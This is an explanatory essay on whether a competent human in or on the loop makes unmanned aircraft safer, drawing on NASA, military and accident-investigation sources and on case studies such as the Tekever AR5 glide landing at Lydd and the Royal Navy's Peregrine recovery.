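# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of unmanned aircraft: does a competent human in command make them safer?

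## What it means to be in the loop, on the loop and in command

An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board. The smallest are the size of insects, and one of the largest, the Global Hawk, is a reconnaissance jet that weighs about 6,700 kg. Police forces, farmers, surveyors, delivery companies and armies fly them. Nearly every flight has a remote pilot, who controls or supervises the aircraft from somewhere else through a control station and a radio connection called the control link.

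People disagree about how much the remote pilot should do. The aircraft can wait for a human decision at each step, or it can fly itself while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Some people want a competent human in command because a human can save a flight that the machine would lose. Others expect that once the machine is reliable, humans will lose more aircraft than they save.

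Unmanned aircraft crash more often than manned ones. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a chapter from NASA's Ames Research Center, Alan Hobbs reports that in 2015 accidents destroyed the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reapers at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, about ten times the rate for its manned aircraft (0.41). Hobbs attributes part of the general gap to uncertified parts and missing backup systems, and part to designers who gave too little thought to the person at the controls.

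### One flight, told twice

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a scenario, developed with emergency responders, in which drones search for a person who has fallen into a river. The scenario was written for DroneResponse, a system of cooperating drones, but a version with one aircraft and one remote pilot is enough here.

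In the first version, the pilot approves each step. The aircraft stays on the ground until she accepts the search pattern. It then flies along the river while a vision program scans the camera's images for people. At one bend, the program's confidence that it has detected a person passes a set threshold. The aircraft sends her the picture and waits for her decision. She decides that the shape is a person and orders the aircraft to track it. When the battery runs low, an alert appears on her screen, and she orders the aircraft home.

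Now suppose the pilot is watching during the same river search, with the same shape in the water. The aircraft takes off and searches by itself. When its confidence passes the threshold, it immediately starts tracking the shape, reports the position, and prompts her to confirm while it follows. If the shape is a log, she cancels. When the battery runs low, the same alert appears as before, and after a while the aircraft turns for home unless she forbids it, which she might do if no other aircraft or boat has the victim in view.

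Her screen looks much the same on both flights, but the outcome differs if she does nothing because she is distracted or overloaded, or because the link has dropped. On the first flight, nobody tracks the victim, and an aircraft that strictly followed its rules would stay out until its battery died. On the second, the aircraft tracks the victim and returns home, even if either action is a mistake.

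A person is in the loop, then, when she makes or approves each decision before the aircraft acts on it. She is on the loop when the aircraft acts by itself while she monitors it and can intervene. If the aircraft completes the flight with nobody able or expected to intervene, people are out of the loop. Marchbank, in *The unseen hand*, an article in the magazine Flight Safety Australia, gets nearly the same three definitions from Mitchell Bannink, an airline first officer who is also chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide. Bannink thought that most civilian drone flying was still at the in-the-loop stage, "one or 2 steps into the journey" towards the others. (That was in 2023 or a little later, and the journey has gone on since.)

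These labels fit single decisions better than whole aircraft, because actual systems mix them. Agrawal and colleagues note that most drones have a built-in rule to land or fly home when the battery is low or something breaks, so even a pilot who approves everything else is only on the loop for that decision. Pilots in DroneResponse can also change the arrangement in flight. A pilot who sees fog coming in, and knows that the vision program was never trained on fog, can require the aircraft to ask before tracking.

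### Loops inside loops

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller, such as a thermostat, measures the state of a system, compares it with the desired state, makes a correction and measures again. An aircraft in flight needs several of these loops at once, one inside another.

The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. If a gust lifts one wing, this loop has to bring it down again within a fraction of a second. The navigation loop sits outside it, taking the aircraft from waypoint to waypoint and keeping it out of forbidden airspace. Its corrections can often wait seconds, sometimes minutes. The outermost loop manages the mission, including which stretch of river to search, whether a shape is a victim, and when to give up. Each loop sets the target for the one inside it. The mission loop sets a place, the navigation loop turns that place into headings and heights, and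 the stabilising loop turns those into movements of rotors or control surfaces. A further loop runs alongside these to check fuel, engine and link, and it is the last one a busy person looks at.

If the inner loop fails, the outer ones are useless, since a tumbling drone cannot search a river. A person can hand the stabilising to an autopilot and keep the navigation and the mission, or hand over the navigation too and keep only the mission. Engineers call this supervisory control, where a person sets goals and limits and automation does the moment-to-moment flying. This frees up the person's attention, most of which hand-flying would use.

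US Air Force aircraft show the difference. *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes Predators and Reapers as flown remotely by pilots using stick and rudder, while a person directs the largely automated Global Hawk by keyboard and mouse. The Global Hawk's pilot is therefore no longer in the inner control loop but is still in the outer ones.

The split can also change during a flight. *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies*, a chapter of a US Air Force study from the mid-1990s, reported that the Predator of the time needed manual take-offs and landings, whereas DarkStar's designers set out to automate everything from taxiing onwards. The study group complained that developers too often assumed they should automate whatever they could. It wanted them to choose the degree of automation for each function, on a scale from manual work through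 remote operation and supervision to independence.

### Where the two phrases came from

That chapter uses "human-in-the-loop" only for simulations with real people at the consoles. Its "supervised" category describes the on-the-loop role well enough, though the chapter doesn't call it that.

By the start of the 2000s people were using "in the loop" of the aircraft themselves. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Experts*, written before the first flight of the X-45, an experimental unmanned combat aircraft, reports an assurance from Colonel Mike Leahy that a human battle manager would always be in the loop. Leahy managed the programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. "In the loop" here meant approving one kind of decision and watching the rest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Heavyweight Contender*, from 2002, says the operator would have no joystick and probably no pilot's training.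 He or she would start the missions, monitor the health of three to five aircraft, and consent to the release of weapons. The aircraft would do everything else, from take-off to landing.

"In the loop" can also be used so broadly that it excludes no form of control. Reising and Taylor, introducing a task group's work on uninhabited military vehicles in about 2006, wrote that operators "will always be in the loop in some fashion".

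A human "on the loop" watches the system. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) assumes that robust command and control makes possible "supervisory control ('man on the loop')". It predicts that humans will increasingly be on the loop instead of in it, monitoring the execution of certain decisions and able to override the system or change its level of autonomy at any moment. This is an early use of the phrase for unmanned aircraft, but may not be the first. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the plan.

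The older phrase, "in the loop", has never had a single agreed meaning. Hobbs contrasts a supervisor with a "human-in-the-loop manual controller", which ties being in the loop to working the controls by hand, while Bannink defines it by who makes the decisions. Military writers also use "in the loop" and "on the loop" for decisions to fire weapons, which is a different question from whether the aircraft flies safely.

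### Four things called control

"Human control" of an unmanned aircraft can mean at least four things, and a person can have any one without the others.

The simplest way to be in the loop is to move the controls. When the pilot's hand moves left, the aircraft goes left, so the pilot is part of the loop that stabilises the aircraft, and slips of the hand directly affect the flight path.

A pilot can also control an aircraft by approving its actions in advance, which doesn't require a stick. Engineers call this management by consent, and the pilot on the first river flight had this authority. It works where there is time to wait for an answer, and it protects the flight only if she looks carefully at the picture before she says yes.

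With a veto (management by exception), the aircraft announces or begins an action and the pilot can stop it, but she has to notice, disagree and act before the action becomes irreversible. If the aircraft starts pursuing a log, she can cancel the pursuit and lose only a few seconds of battery power. A veto on a landing is of very little use half a second before touchdown, even if the procedures clearly provide for it.

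A human in command is a named person who has final authority over a flight and is responsible for it, no matter who or what moves the controls. Airline captains hold this position while the first officer or the autopilot flies, and aviation law has its own definitions of it. The Air Force study group of the 1990s assumed that however much designers automated, the human was "still responsible for the successful accomplishment of the mission" (*Human Systems and Enabling Technologies*). But a remote pilot can be responsible for an aircraft even when she has no means of controlling it.

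These distinctions matter when interpreting accidents. If a pilot crashes an aircraft by moving the wrong lever, that is evidence against giving pilots that lever. It is much weaker evidence against having a person who can call off the flight, and it has little bearing on who should be accountable for the flight.

### What the radio link rules out

Designers' choice among these kinds of control is limited by the time commands take to travel by radio. A command sent through a nearby ground antenna takes around 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, according to Hobbs, and most of that is signal processing at either end. The picture takes about as long to come back, so the pilot sees the effect of a command roughly 200 milliseconds after giving it. Through a satellite, the round trip can take 1,000 milliseconds or more. Hobbs takes the satellite figure from a 2006 publication, and newer equipment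 may well be faster, but a signal relayed through a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 km up, still spends about 500 milliseconds of each round trip travelling.

A one-second delay is very long for a pilot trying to hold a wing level. She sees a roll that began some time ago and corrects it, but the aircraft rolls further before the correction arrives, so she adds more. Both corrections then take effect and the aircraft rolls the other way. Delays of less than 100 milliseconds can spoil this sort of tracking task, and delays that vary are worse. A hobbyist with a model aeroplane has an easier time because he watches the aircraft directly, so only his commands are delayed.

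Delay also impairs slower tasks. One remote pilot told Hobbs's research team about an aircraft with a stuck throttle that should have levelled off at a commanded altitude. The pilot had only digital gauges, whose readings were delayed, and could not tell that the aircraft was still climbing until it was 300 feet too high.

An aircraft that needed continuous human corrections would be hard to fly over a satellite link, and any interruption of the link could destroy it. Hobbs writes that virtually all remotely piloted aircraft therefore carry some automation, and that the pilot becomes a supervisor. Even with the Reaper, which is flown with stick and rudder, the Air Force for years gave take-offs and landings to a separate crew near the runway, who had a direct radio link.

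### When the link drops

No control link works all the time, so an unmanned aircraft needs a lost-link procedure, a pre-programmed flight for when the link is interrupted and the aircraft cannot receive instructions from its operator. Hobbs divides a lost-link event into three stages.

When the link drops, the aircraft first carries on with the last command it received. Outages can last milliseconds or hours, so an onboard timer measures each one to keep the aircraft from turning for home at every brief interruption. Near an airport, the timer may have to run out after a few seconds. Elsewhere, the aircraft may be able to follow its planned route safely for much longer. The danger in this stage is that any command may be the last one the aircraft receives. For example, a pilot may turn it briefly towards rising ground and lose the link before sending the command to turn back.

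Pilots also work around the timer. One pilot's aircraft kept losing the link, turning for home, regaining the link and resuming the mission, burning fuel each time. The pilot set the time-out to just short of the mission's full length, which stopped the aircraft from turning back but also removed most of the timer's protection.

When the timer runs out, the second stage begins and the aircraft flies its procedure. This may be a climb to regain the signal or a longer flight to a chosen position. Pilots may need to revise the procedure as often as every ten minutes, because a route that was safe at take-off can be deadly two hours later. On one flight nobody revised it, and for a time the stored route to the next waypoint led through terrain. The link happened to hold, and the crew found the error during the handover to the next shift.

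In the third stage, the link returns and the pilot regains control. Any inputs she made while the link was down can cause a sudden change in the aircraft's flight, so she has to check them before deciding whether the original plan still makes sense.

Hobbs would treat a lost link as a non-normal event, comparable to a diversion, rather than as an emergency. That seems right so long as everyone, including air traffic control, knows what the aircraft is about to do. But the pilot's voice radio usually runs through the same link and fails with it. One crew lost their link, then realised they did not have the controllers' telephone number and took a few minutes to find it.

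Crews can also cause lost links. They can fly the aircraft out of range or behind a hill, select the wrong frequency, pull out a cable, or let a screen lock shut them out of the control station. Hobbs knew of no study of how often people, rather than the radio, cause lost links.

A pilot can also lose control of an aircraft while the link is still connected. On 6 August 2021, a Global Hawk had been flying for 14 hours when the workstation on the ground locked up. The aircraft had a programmed return to base for this kind of failure, but a lost-link timer responds only to a loss of radio signal, so a frozen workstation that is still connected does not trigger it. According to Marchbank, who draws on the Air Force's accident report, the pilot did not cut the link. The Global Hawk came back too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground north of Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota.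 The investigators found that if the pilot had cut the link, the aircraft would have descended as published and been on a normal approach.

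## The arguments for and against a competent human in command

The Global Hawk crash near Grand Forks can support either side. A more competent pilot might have saved the aircraft by cutting the link, but an aircraft that flew home by itself would not have depended on the workstation that froze.

A single crash can't settle whether a competent human in command makes unmanned aircraft safer. Answering that question requires separating the claims for and against human command, then weighing its benefits against its harms.

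### Three things a human might add

The case for the human is really three claims. They rest on different mechanisms, and better technology weakens some of them faster than others.

One argument for a human in command is that a person can back up equipment that fails. A backup is useful to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the thing it backs up. A second copy of an autopilot program contains the same programming errors as the first, so it can't protect against them, but a person might. NASA planned for a human backup in 2007, when it flew Ikhana, a large unmanned aircraft, over wildfires in the western United States. According to Hobbs, planners picked more than 280 places where Ikhana could come down if its engine failed permanently. In such an emergency, the pilot may have to act early, choosing a site and checking the camera picture for people on the ground, because the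 link to the aircraft may drop as it descends.

A remote pilot can only back up what she can reach through the link, so she can't help when a failure also takes down the link. Designers can also automate the backup. Cameron Devries of Textron Systems Australia, the company behind the small Aerosonde drone, told Marchbank about emergency procedures that start automatically. If the engine fails, the aircraft cuts its electrical load and heads back to base, which gives the operator some time to think.

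Another argument for a human in command is that people can adapt to situations nobody planned for. Lachter, Hobbs and Holbrook (2021), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, use the term "competency box" for the scenarios and environments that a system's designers had in mind. Real flights sometimes leave the box, and human operators can see and act outside it. One of the remote pilots Hobbs interviewed was flying a heading assigned by air traffic control when a display showed another aircraft converging. The controllers had no information about it. The crew found the aircraft with the on-board camera. Its pilot was on another frequency and did not know they were there. The remote pilot manoeuvred out of the way.

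That rescue took some improvising, but automation can be designed to handle more situations. Hobbs expected future unmanned aircraft to need collision avoidance that acts without waiting for the pilot, and an aircraft with a good system of this kind wouldn't have needed the camera trick.

The belief that people improvise better than machines dates back at least to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each did better. *Human Autonomy Integration*, a set of slides by NASA's Jay Shively, reproduces the list. Fitts rated people better at improvisation, judgement and inductive reasoning, and machines better at quick responses and repetitive work. He also rated people better at storing very large amounts of information for long periods, which nobody would claim now, because any such list depends on the machines of its time.

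The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) records a workshop talk by the engineering professor Mary Cummings. She showed that a few pieces of tape could make a computer vision program read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and concluded that such programs were too "brittle" for safety-critical systems. She would fully automate well-practised skills and keep humans in the loop where uncertainty is likely. Machine vision has improved a good deal since 2018, but her example still shows why adaptation is the hardest of the human's contributions to replace, because a program can pass every test its designers thought of and fail in a situation they didn't foresee. BALPA, the British pilots' union, makes a similar argument about passenger aircraft, citing paragliders, holes in runways and "automation glitches". Its members would lose work to pilotless airliners, but the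 hazards it cites are real.

The remaining claim is that humans fill gaps the technology leaves. Unlike an unforeseen situation, a gap is something the designers know about or could easily find out about. Some control stations, for instance, show pitch and roll only as digits, which makes it hard to see which way the angle is changing. One of Hobbs's pilots reported the extra work of writing the numbers down to keep track. Pilots also fill a gap when they keep the lost-link route up to date.

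The argument that a pilot is needed to fill gaps in the system is very strong for an aircraft that has those gaps, because removing the pilot without changing anything else would leave nobody to do that work. The argument is weak in the long run, since a better display or a self-updating route would make the work unnecessary.

In *The Human Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs and Null asked 23 remote pilots, in groups of two or three, to recall hazards and errors, as well as occasions when somebody put a hazard or error right. The pilots described 90 incidents. Their accounts are good evidence that such rescues happen, but they can't show how often, because nobody counted the flights and people remember some events better than others.

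### What competence requires

All of these claims assume a competent human. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review from UNSW Canberra, divides competence into knowledge, gained from formal or informal teaching; skills, gained from teaching, practice or both; and other attributes, such as innate abilities. There is little research on these. The review's search found over 97,000 publications on unmanned aircraft since 2000, but only 959 that also dealt with human factors. Much of the human research also concerns large military aircraft flown by teams, whereas a typical civilian pilot works alone, flying a small rotorcraft within sight.

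The pilot of a highly automated aircraft most needs to know how the automation behaves. Kurt Carraway, a former Global Hawk instructor, says in the National Academies' *Considerations for a Remote Pilot in Command* (2018) that his training unit spent much more time on the aircraft's logic than on landings, because a Global Hawk lands itself. A pilot who doesn't know what the aircraft will do after a failure can't anticipate it or tell a fault from a programmed response. Some programmed responses never appear on a normal flight, but the pilot still has to know what would trigger them. Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, a paper for the UN's civil aviation agency ICAO, give the examples of automatic terrain avoidance and geofencing, which keeps an aircraft inside a programmed boundary.

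The pilot also needs current skill, which logbook hours measure poorly. Shively and colleagues point out that a pilot who handles only the cruise can log many hours without a take-off or landing, while one who does only take-offs and landings gets plenty of practice in very few hours.

Conventional pilots may not have the right skills for flying unmanned aircraft. The Canberra review describes an experiment with 30 people in which experienced pilots were no better than experienced video gamers at landing a simulated drone. In another experiment, professional pilots and gamers were similarly confident when making decisions as supervisors of an unmanned aircraft, and more confident than the other groups, though confidence doesn't show that their decisions were accurate. The Norwegian police found that tests of spatial ability and attention best predicted how well officers flew in a simulator.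 These small studies of simulated flying don't justify letting gamers fly large aircraft, but they suggest that a conventional licence is not a reliable sign of competence with unmanned ones. The Canberra reviewers found few if any selection tests designed for civilian remote pilots.

Even a well-trained pilot needs information and time. Hobbs mentions one who was apparently unaware, shortly before a crash, that the aircraft was upside down. Shively's slides show a control station where turning on the autopilot could take 22 keystrokes. They also report a NASA simulation in which pilots who could steer only by changing waypoints took significantly longer to comply with air traffic control than pilots who had either a quick-entry autopilot or a stick and throttle. Some of what looks like a pilot's competence is therefore due to the control station.

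ICAO's airworthiness standards for aeroplanes already require that a pilot can control the aircraft "without requiring exceptional skill, alertness or strength". The alertness part of this standard is the hardest to meet when the pilot spends most of a shift watching.

### Why a competent human can still do harm

Marchbank retells an old aviation joke in which the ideal flight crew is a pilot and a dog. The pilot feeds the dog, and the dog bites the pilot if he touches anything.

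In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice this means watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

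Engineers install the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it's doing the job properly. If it makes decisions faster than she can follow, or from more information than she can take in, she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Her attention is also likely to fade. Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

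Taking over is no easier, because manual skills fade without use, and so does the ability to recall how the system works. An operator who has just been controlling a process by hand knows its present state and roughly what it will do next, but one who has only been monitoring it has to work this out after the alarm sounds. The situation is also abnormal by definition, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the best automatic systems, which rarely need a human, may require the most spending on operator training. She suggested remedies such as better alarms and displays, regular periods of manual control, and simulators, rather than removing the operator.

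Later writers on aviation largely agree with her about monitoring. The Australian regulator, CASA (2021), calls humans "notoriously unreliable at monitoring systems" and complains that many automated systems rely on them to do it. Hobbs cites a 2006 study that found high levels of boredom and chronic fatigue among Predator pilots. Keeping windows and visitors out of a control room reduces distractions but also makes it more monotonous. A drowsy pilot may have to go from doing nothing to handling an emergency within seconds, and being startled slows the pilot's response.

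Pilots' skills can fade when they rarely fly by hand. In a talk at the US transport department's Volpe Center, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett said that airline pilots fly by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight. The pilot of an aircraft that lands itself may never fly it by hand.

Shively's slides describe two approaches to designing automation. Under the "leftover" principle, designers automate as much as is feasible, assume that the automation will work as planned, and give the human the remaining tasks. Under the user-centred approach, they start from what the human is trying to do, make the automation's behaviour easy to see, and let the human use more or less of it as conditions change. Shively favours the user-centred approach because leaving people out of the loop, he says, makes systems brittle and slows reactions to alerts. *How to make the most of your human*,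 a paper about airliner cockpits, similarly advises designers to decide why a human is needed at all before they divide up the work.

Even in a well-designed role, a person who has any control can use it wrongly. Some harmful actions are slips. One remote pilot, hurrying to lower the landing gear, shut down the engine instead because the two switches were side by side. Another, in Hobbs and Null's collection, also meant to lower the gear but switched off the system that keeps the aircraft stable, and recovered after it had banked 20 degrees. The first Global Hawk to be lost crashed because someone mistakenly sent it a flight termination message, the command that deliberately ends a flight.

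In another incident, an operator put a manual down on a keyboard, and the pressure on the keys armed flight termination. The operator noticed the countdown and cancelled it. This counts as a rescue, but the countdown would not have started without an operator at the station.

Pilots can also override an aircraft that is doing the right thing. One pilot told Hobbs and Null that when a colleague moves the camera during a landing, the aircraft appears to turn, and the pilot has to concentrate on not correcting it. From the control station, it can be hard to know whether the pilot or the aircraft is wrong. Hobbs describes an aircraft that entered a holding pattern by turning the opposite way from what the pilot wanted. The pilot overrode it, it did the same thing again, and a further attempt worked. Hobbs presents this as a successful recovery, and it may well have been, but the pilot's account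 doesn't rule out a wrong input at the start.

Accident statistics make the human look worse than this evidence does. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) note in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that analysts find human error in up to 80% of accidents, and that people use this figure to justify removing humans. But airlines collect a lot of data on failures and hardly any on how people make ordinary flights succeed. Even if pilots saved a hundred flights for each one they crashed, accident records would include only the crashes.

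### The break-even point

To compare the rescues with the harm, let p be the automation failure rate, the chance that the automation would lose the aircraft on a given flight if no human could intervene.

Now add a human. On the flights that the automation would have lost, she saves a fraction q, the rescue rate, so p(1 − q) are still lost. On the flights that the automation would have completed, which make up 1 − p of the total, she loses a fraction w, the harmful intervention rate. This includes losses from the equipment that gives her control, such as a frozen workstation. Losses per flight are now

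p(1 − q) + (1 − p)w.

The human helps only if this is less than p, which simplifies to

pq > (1 − p)w.

The left side is the flights she saves and the right side is the flights she costs. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even failure rate:

p = w/(q + w).

If the automation fails more often than this, the human reduces losses. If it fails less often, she adds to them.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose a pilot in the loop saves 80% of failing flights (q = 0.8) but loses one good flight in 2,000 (w = 1/2,000), because she handles the aircraft constantly. A pilot on the loop saves only half (q = 0.5), because she notices some problems too late, but touches the aircraft so seldom that she loses one good flight in 20,000 (w = 1/20,000). Losses per 100,000 flights are then:

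| Automation failure rate (p) | No human | Human on the loop | Human in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 200 | 105 | 90 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 15 | 54 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 5.5 | 50 |

In the middle row, the automation alone would lose 20 aircraft. A pilot in the loop would save 16 of them but lose about 50 others. A pilot on the loop would save 10 of them and lose 5 others.

With these figures, the break-even failure rate is about 1 in 1,600 flights for a pilot in the loop and about 1 in 10,000 for a pilot on the loop. Keeping the pilot in the loop is best only when the automation fails more often than about once in 670 flights. Between 1 in 670 and 1 in 10,000, keeping the pilot on the loop is best, and when failures are rarer than that, the aircraft does better alone. Both sides can therefore be right, about different aircraft or about the same aircraft at different times.

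By the same formula, a pilot in the loop who rescued every failing flight would lower the break-even rate only from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 2,000, while halving w would lower it to 1 in 3,200. The rescue rate can't go above 1, but w can keep falling, so once the automation is fairly good, preventing harmful interventions matters more than training pilots to rescue more failing flights.

### What the formula leaves out

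The example keeps q fixed while p falls, but Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to doubt that q would stay fixed. A pilot who sees a failure every month will probably handle it better than one who sees her first in ten years. If q for the pilot on the loop dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, her break-even rate would move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. In the middle row of the table, total losses would then be 23 with her and 20 with nobody there. Frequent simulator practice, which is more or less what Bainbridge recommended, might keep q high.

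The design of the controls also affects w. Moving the engine switch away from the gear switch lowers it, as does following a guideline that Hobbs helped to write, which requires two distinct and dissimilar actions before flight termination, with warnings to the crew. A single value of w also hides differences between decisions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends keeping humans in the loop for separate decisions with plenty of time between them, such as planning a route, and on the loop where a human may be too slow to approve each action. It reserves out-of-the-loop operation for cases such as when regular communication is impossible.

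The failure rate p is the hardest number to get. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 100,000, an operator needs about 300,000 flights with no losses and no human rescues of the automation. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those on the test flights, while adaptation matters when conditions are different.

An average p can also combine flights with very different risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 100,000 flights, 99,000 stay inside the competency box, where the automation fails once in 100,000 flights, and 1,000 go outside it, where it fails once in 50. With no human, about 21 aircraft are lost. With the pilot from the example on the loop for every flight, about 15 are lost, and with her in the loop for every flight, about 54. If she is in the loop for only the 1,000 difficult flights, the figure is between 5 and 6. This is roughly what Cummings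 proposed, and what a DroneResponse pilot does when she sees fog and sets the aircraft to wait for her approval before acting. It requires someone, or some sensor, to recognise the difficult flights in time.

Finally, the formula counts lost aircraft, not injured people. With nobody on board, the right decision in an emergency may be to destroy the aircraft. Shively and colleagues describe a pilot who can either end the flight where it threatens nobody or try to bring a damaged aircraft home over people's houses. They worry that insurance on the aircraft or its cargo could influence the choice. The formula would count the deliberate crash as a failure and the flight over the houses as a success if the aircraft got home.

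## Flights that remote pilots saved

On the afternoon of 29 December 2020, a Tekever AR5 unmanned aircraft was returning to Lydd Airport in Kent from a flight over the English Channel. The AR5 is a twin-engined aeroplane with a wingspan of about 7 metres and a maximum take-off mass of 180 kg. Both engines stopped while the aircraft was circling near the airfield before landing. A pilot standing beside the runway took control and glided it to a landing without damage.

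### Twenty-eight seconds at Lydd

The crew's mission commander, payload operator and two pilots were in the control station. One pilot had just taken over from the other, who stayed to help. An external pilot stood beside the runway and handled take-offs and landings by eye, using his own controller and radio link. A maintenance technician stood with him to pass messages back to the control station.

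Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reconstructed the flight from the logs and the crew's accounts in *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2021). The aircraft came within range of the external pilot's controller at 14:37:30 and began to circle at about 750 feet. The external pilot could hear it but couldn't see it. The mission commander told the pilot in the control station to bring it down to 600 feet, where it was clear of the cloud and the external pilot saw it.

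The control-station pilot loaded the landing route and set the autopilot to follow it. The aircraft flew two more orbits. On the last one, at about 14:46, the autopilot detected an ignition-off command that nobody had sent, and both engines stopped. Nobody could restart them in flight because the AR5 uses an external starter, which is connected before each flight.

The external pilot was waiting to hear that the aircraft had turned downwind, onto the stretch parallel to the runway before the final turns. He saw it level its wings, as he expected, but the nose dropped more than usual. Then he noticed he couldn't hear the engines. He moved the throttles and nothing happened. Seventeen seconds after the ignition command, he began levelling the wings himself, which overrode the autopilot. Eleven seconds after that, he switched to a mode in which he steered the aircraft while its electronics kept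 it stable. He checked that it responded and had the technician tell the others.

The four people in the control station had seen and heard no warning and didn't yet know that anything had failed. The external pilot had already taken control, so the aircraft was heading for the runway instead of flying downwind, and this was the first thing they noticed. The commander saw that it looked low, and the off-going pilot saw that both engines showed zero rpm. The commander ordered the external pilot to take over and went outside to look. The technician replied that the external pilot already had control. The control-station pilot read out the airspeed from then until the landing.

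In its safety case, the document that supported its permission to fly, the operator had instead assumed that the pilot in the control station would notice degraded performance on the instruments and warn the external pilot.

The aircraft was transmitting engine speeds of zero, so the external pilot had no better data than the machine. But the autopilot had received what looked like a valid command and was still in the mode for following the planned route. The pilot recognised the silence as an emergency, abandoned the route and glided the aircraft to the runway. He had the skill to do this from long experience with large radio-controlled models.

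It isn't certain that the aircraft would have crashed without him. According to the safety case, after a double engine failure the aircraft would attempt to land in an area chosen before the flight. The AAIB doesn't say whether it could have done so from that height. The investigators call it "fortuitous" that the engines stopped while he had a good view of the aircraft, which he could not see at all a few minutes earlier.

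### A fault in the rescuer's own link

The false command came through the external pilot's radio link. Fifty times a second, equipment on the aircraft sent the autopilot a number between 0 and 2,047 for each control. For the ignition, a single number above a threshold was enough to command "off", and one wrong binary digit could push the normal value over that threshold. The engine would not restart when the next correct number arrived. The same kind of error in a number for the ailerons would have done almost nothing, because a correct number followed 0.02 seconds later, before the surface had time to move far.

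The AAIB thought electrical noise from the aircraft's power unit had probably corrupted the number. The autopilot ignored this channel when the external pilot's controller was out of range, so the fault could cut the engines only when he was close enough to take over.

The Lydd flight is good evidence that a competent pilot can save an aircraft, but rather poor evidence that having one made this flight safer, because the equipment that gave the external pilot control nearly caused the loss of the aircraft. An AR5 with no receiver for an external pilot couldn't have failed in this way. If the aircraft had been lost, the loss would have counted towards the harmful intervention rate.

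The operator, which also built the aircraft, had seen the fault before. In June 2020, both engines of another AR5 shut down during a ground test in Portugal. Engineers redesigned the component that merged the signals from the aircraft's two receivers, and could not reproduce the shutdown afterwards. They also recommended new autopilot software that would require ten "off" commands in a row, which takes a fifth of a second, before shutting down the engines. The company judged this "not a critical update" and installed it only on new aircraft and those that came back to the factory, so the Lydd aircraft, which had not been back, did not have it.

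After Lydd, the company installed the software on every AR5, disconnected one of the two receivers and bypassed the component that had merged their signals. A new procedure disabled the "off" command unless the aircraft was within 500 metres of the external pilot. The company had also redesigned the power unit to emit less noise.

It also changed the control station. A review found that the old software produced so many warnings in normal flight that crews might silence or ignore them. The new version has two levels of alert, shows each alert without a click, and colours the affected reading. These features could have helped the crew at Lydd. With the other changes in place, though, an external pilot should be much less likely to have to rescue an aircraft.

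### Two feet above the sea

Lieutenant Commander Adrian Hill of the Royal Navy had even less time. He was operating a Peregrine, a 200 kg unmanned helicopter, from the frigate HMS Lancaster in the Gulf of Oman. According to the Royal Navy's *Naval aviator recognised for cat-like reactions to save £2.5m drone helicopter* (2026), the Peregrine had flown a patrol of two and a half hours and was hovering under automatic control at 60 feet, just off the stern, when a computer error sent it down towards the water. Hill saw it drop almost out of the corner of his eye, pressed three buttons in the right order to take manual control, and commanded full climb. He says it came within one or two feet of the sea. He then landed it on the deck manually.

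An object in free fall covers 60 feet in about two seconds. The Peregrine came down more slowly, in a few seconds by Hill's account, but he had no time to diagnose anything. The Navy gave him a Green Endorsement, its highest award for flight safety, which no drone pilot had received before.

The aircraft seems very unlikely to have recovered by itself from two feet, so this is a clearer example than Lydd of a human backing up failed equipment. However, the Navy's account gives no cause beyond "computer error", and Hill points out that the Peregrine was still being tested. Automation can be expected to fail often at that stage, which makes a human worth having.

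Hill and the external pilot at Lydd were both close to their aircraft, with the controls ready, and about to land by hand. Their rescues therefore don't show how well an operator would do after hours of watching a system run normally, which was the situation Bainbridge warned about. Neither pilot had to work through a satellite link, which can take a full second to carry a command up and the result back. Hill estimated that the Peregrine was a quarter of a second from touching the water.

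### Ninety incidents from 23 pilots

Most rescues don't end in an official investigation or an award. NASA researchers tried to collect some of the others by interviewing remote pilots. Hobbs, Cardoza and Null explain in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that they chose interviews because remote pilots had sent relatively few reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of incidents from the people involved. They borrowed their method from the 1940s, when psychologists asked military and other pilots to recall their errors and found that many of the errors reflected badly designed cockpits.

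The participants were experienced volunteers. The researchers kept their names confidential and used only accounts they could make public, which presumably left out some military incidents.

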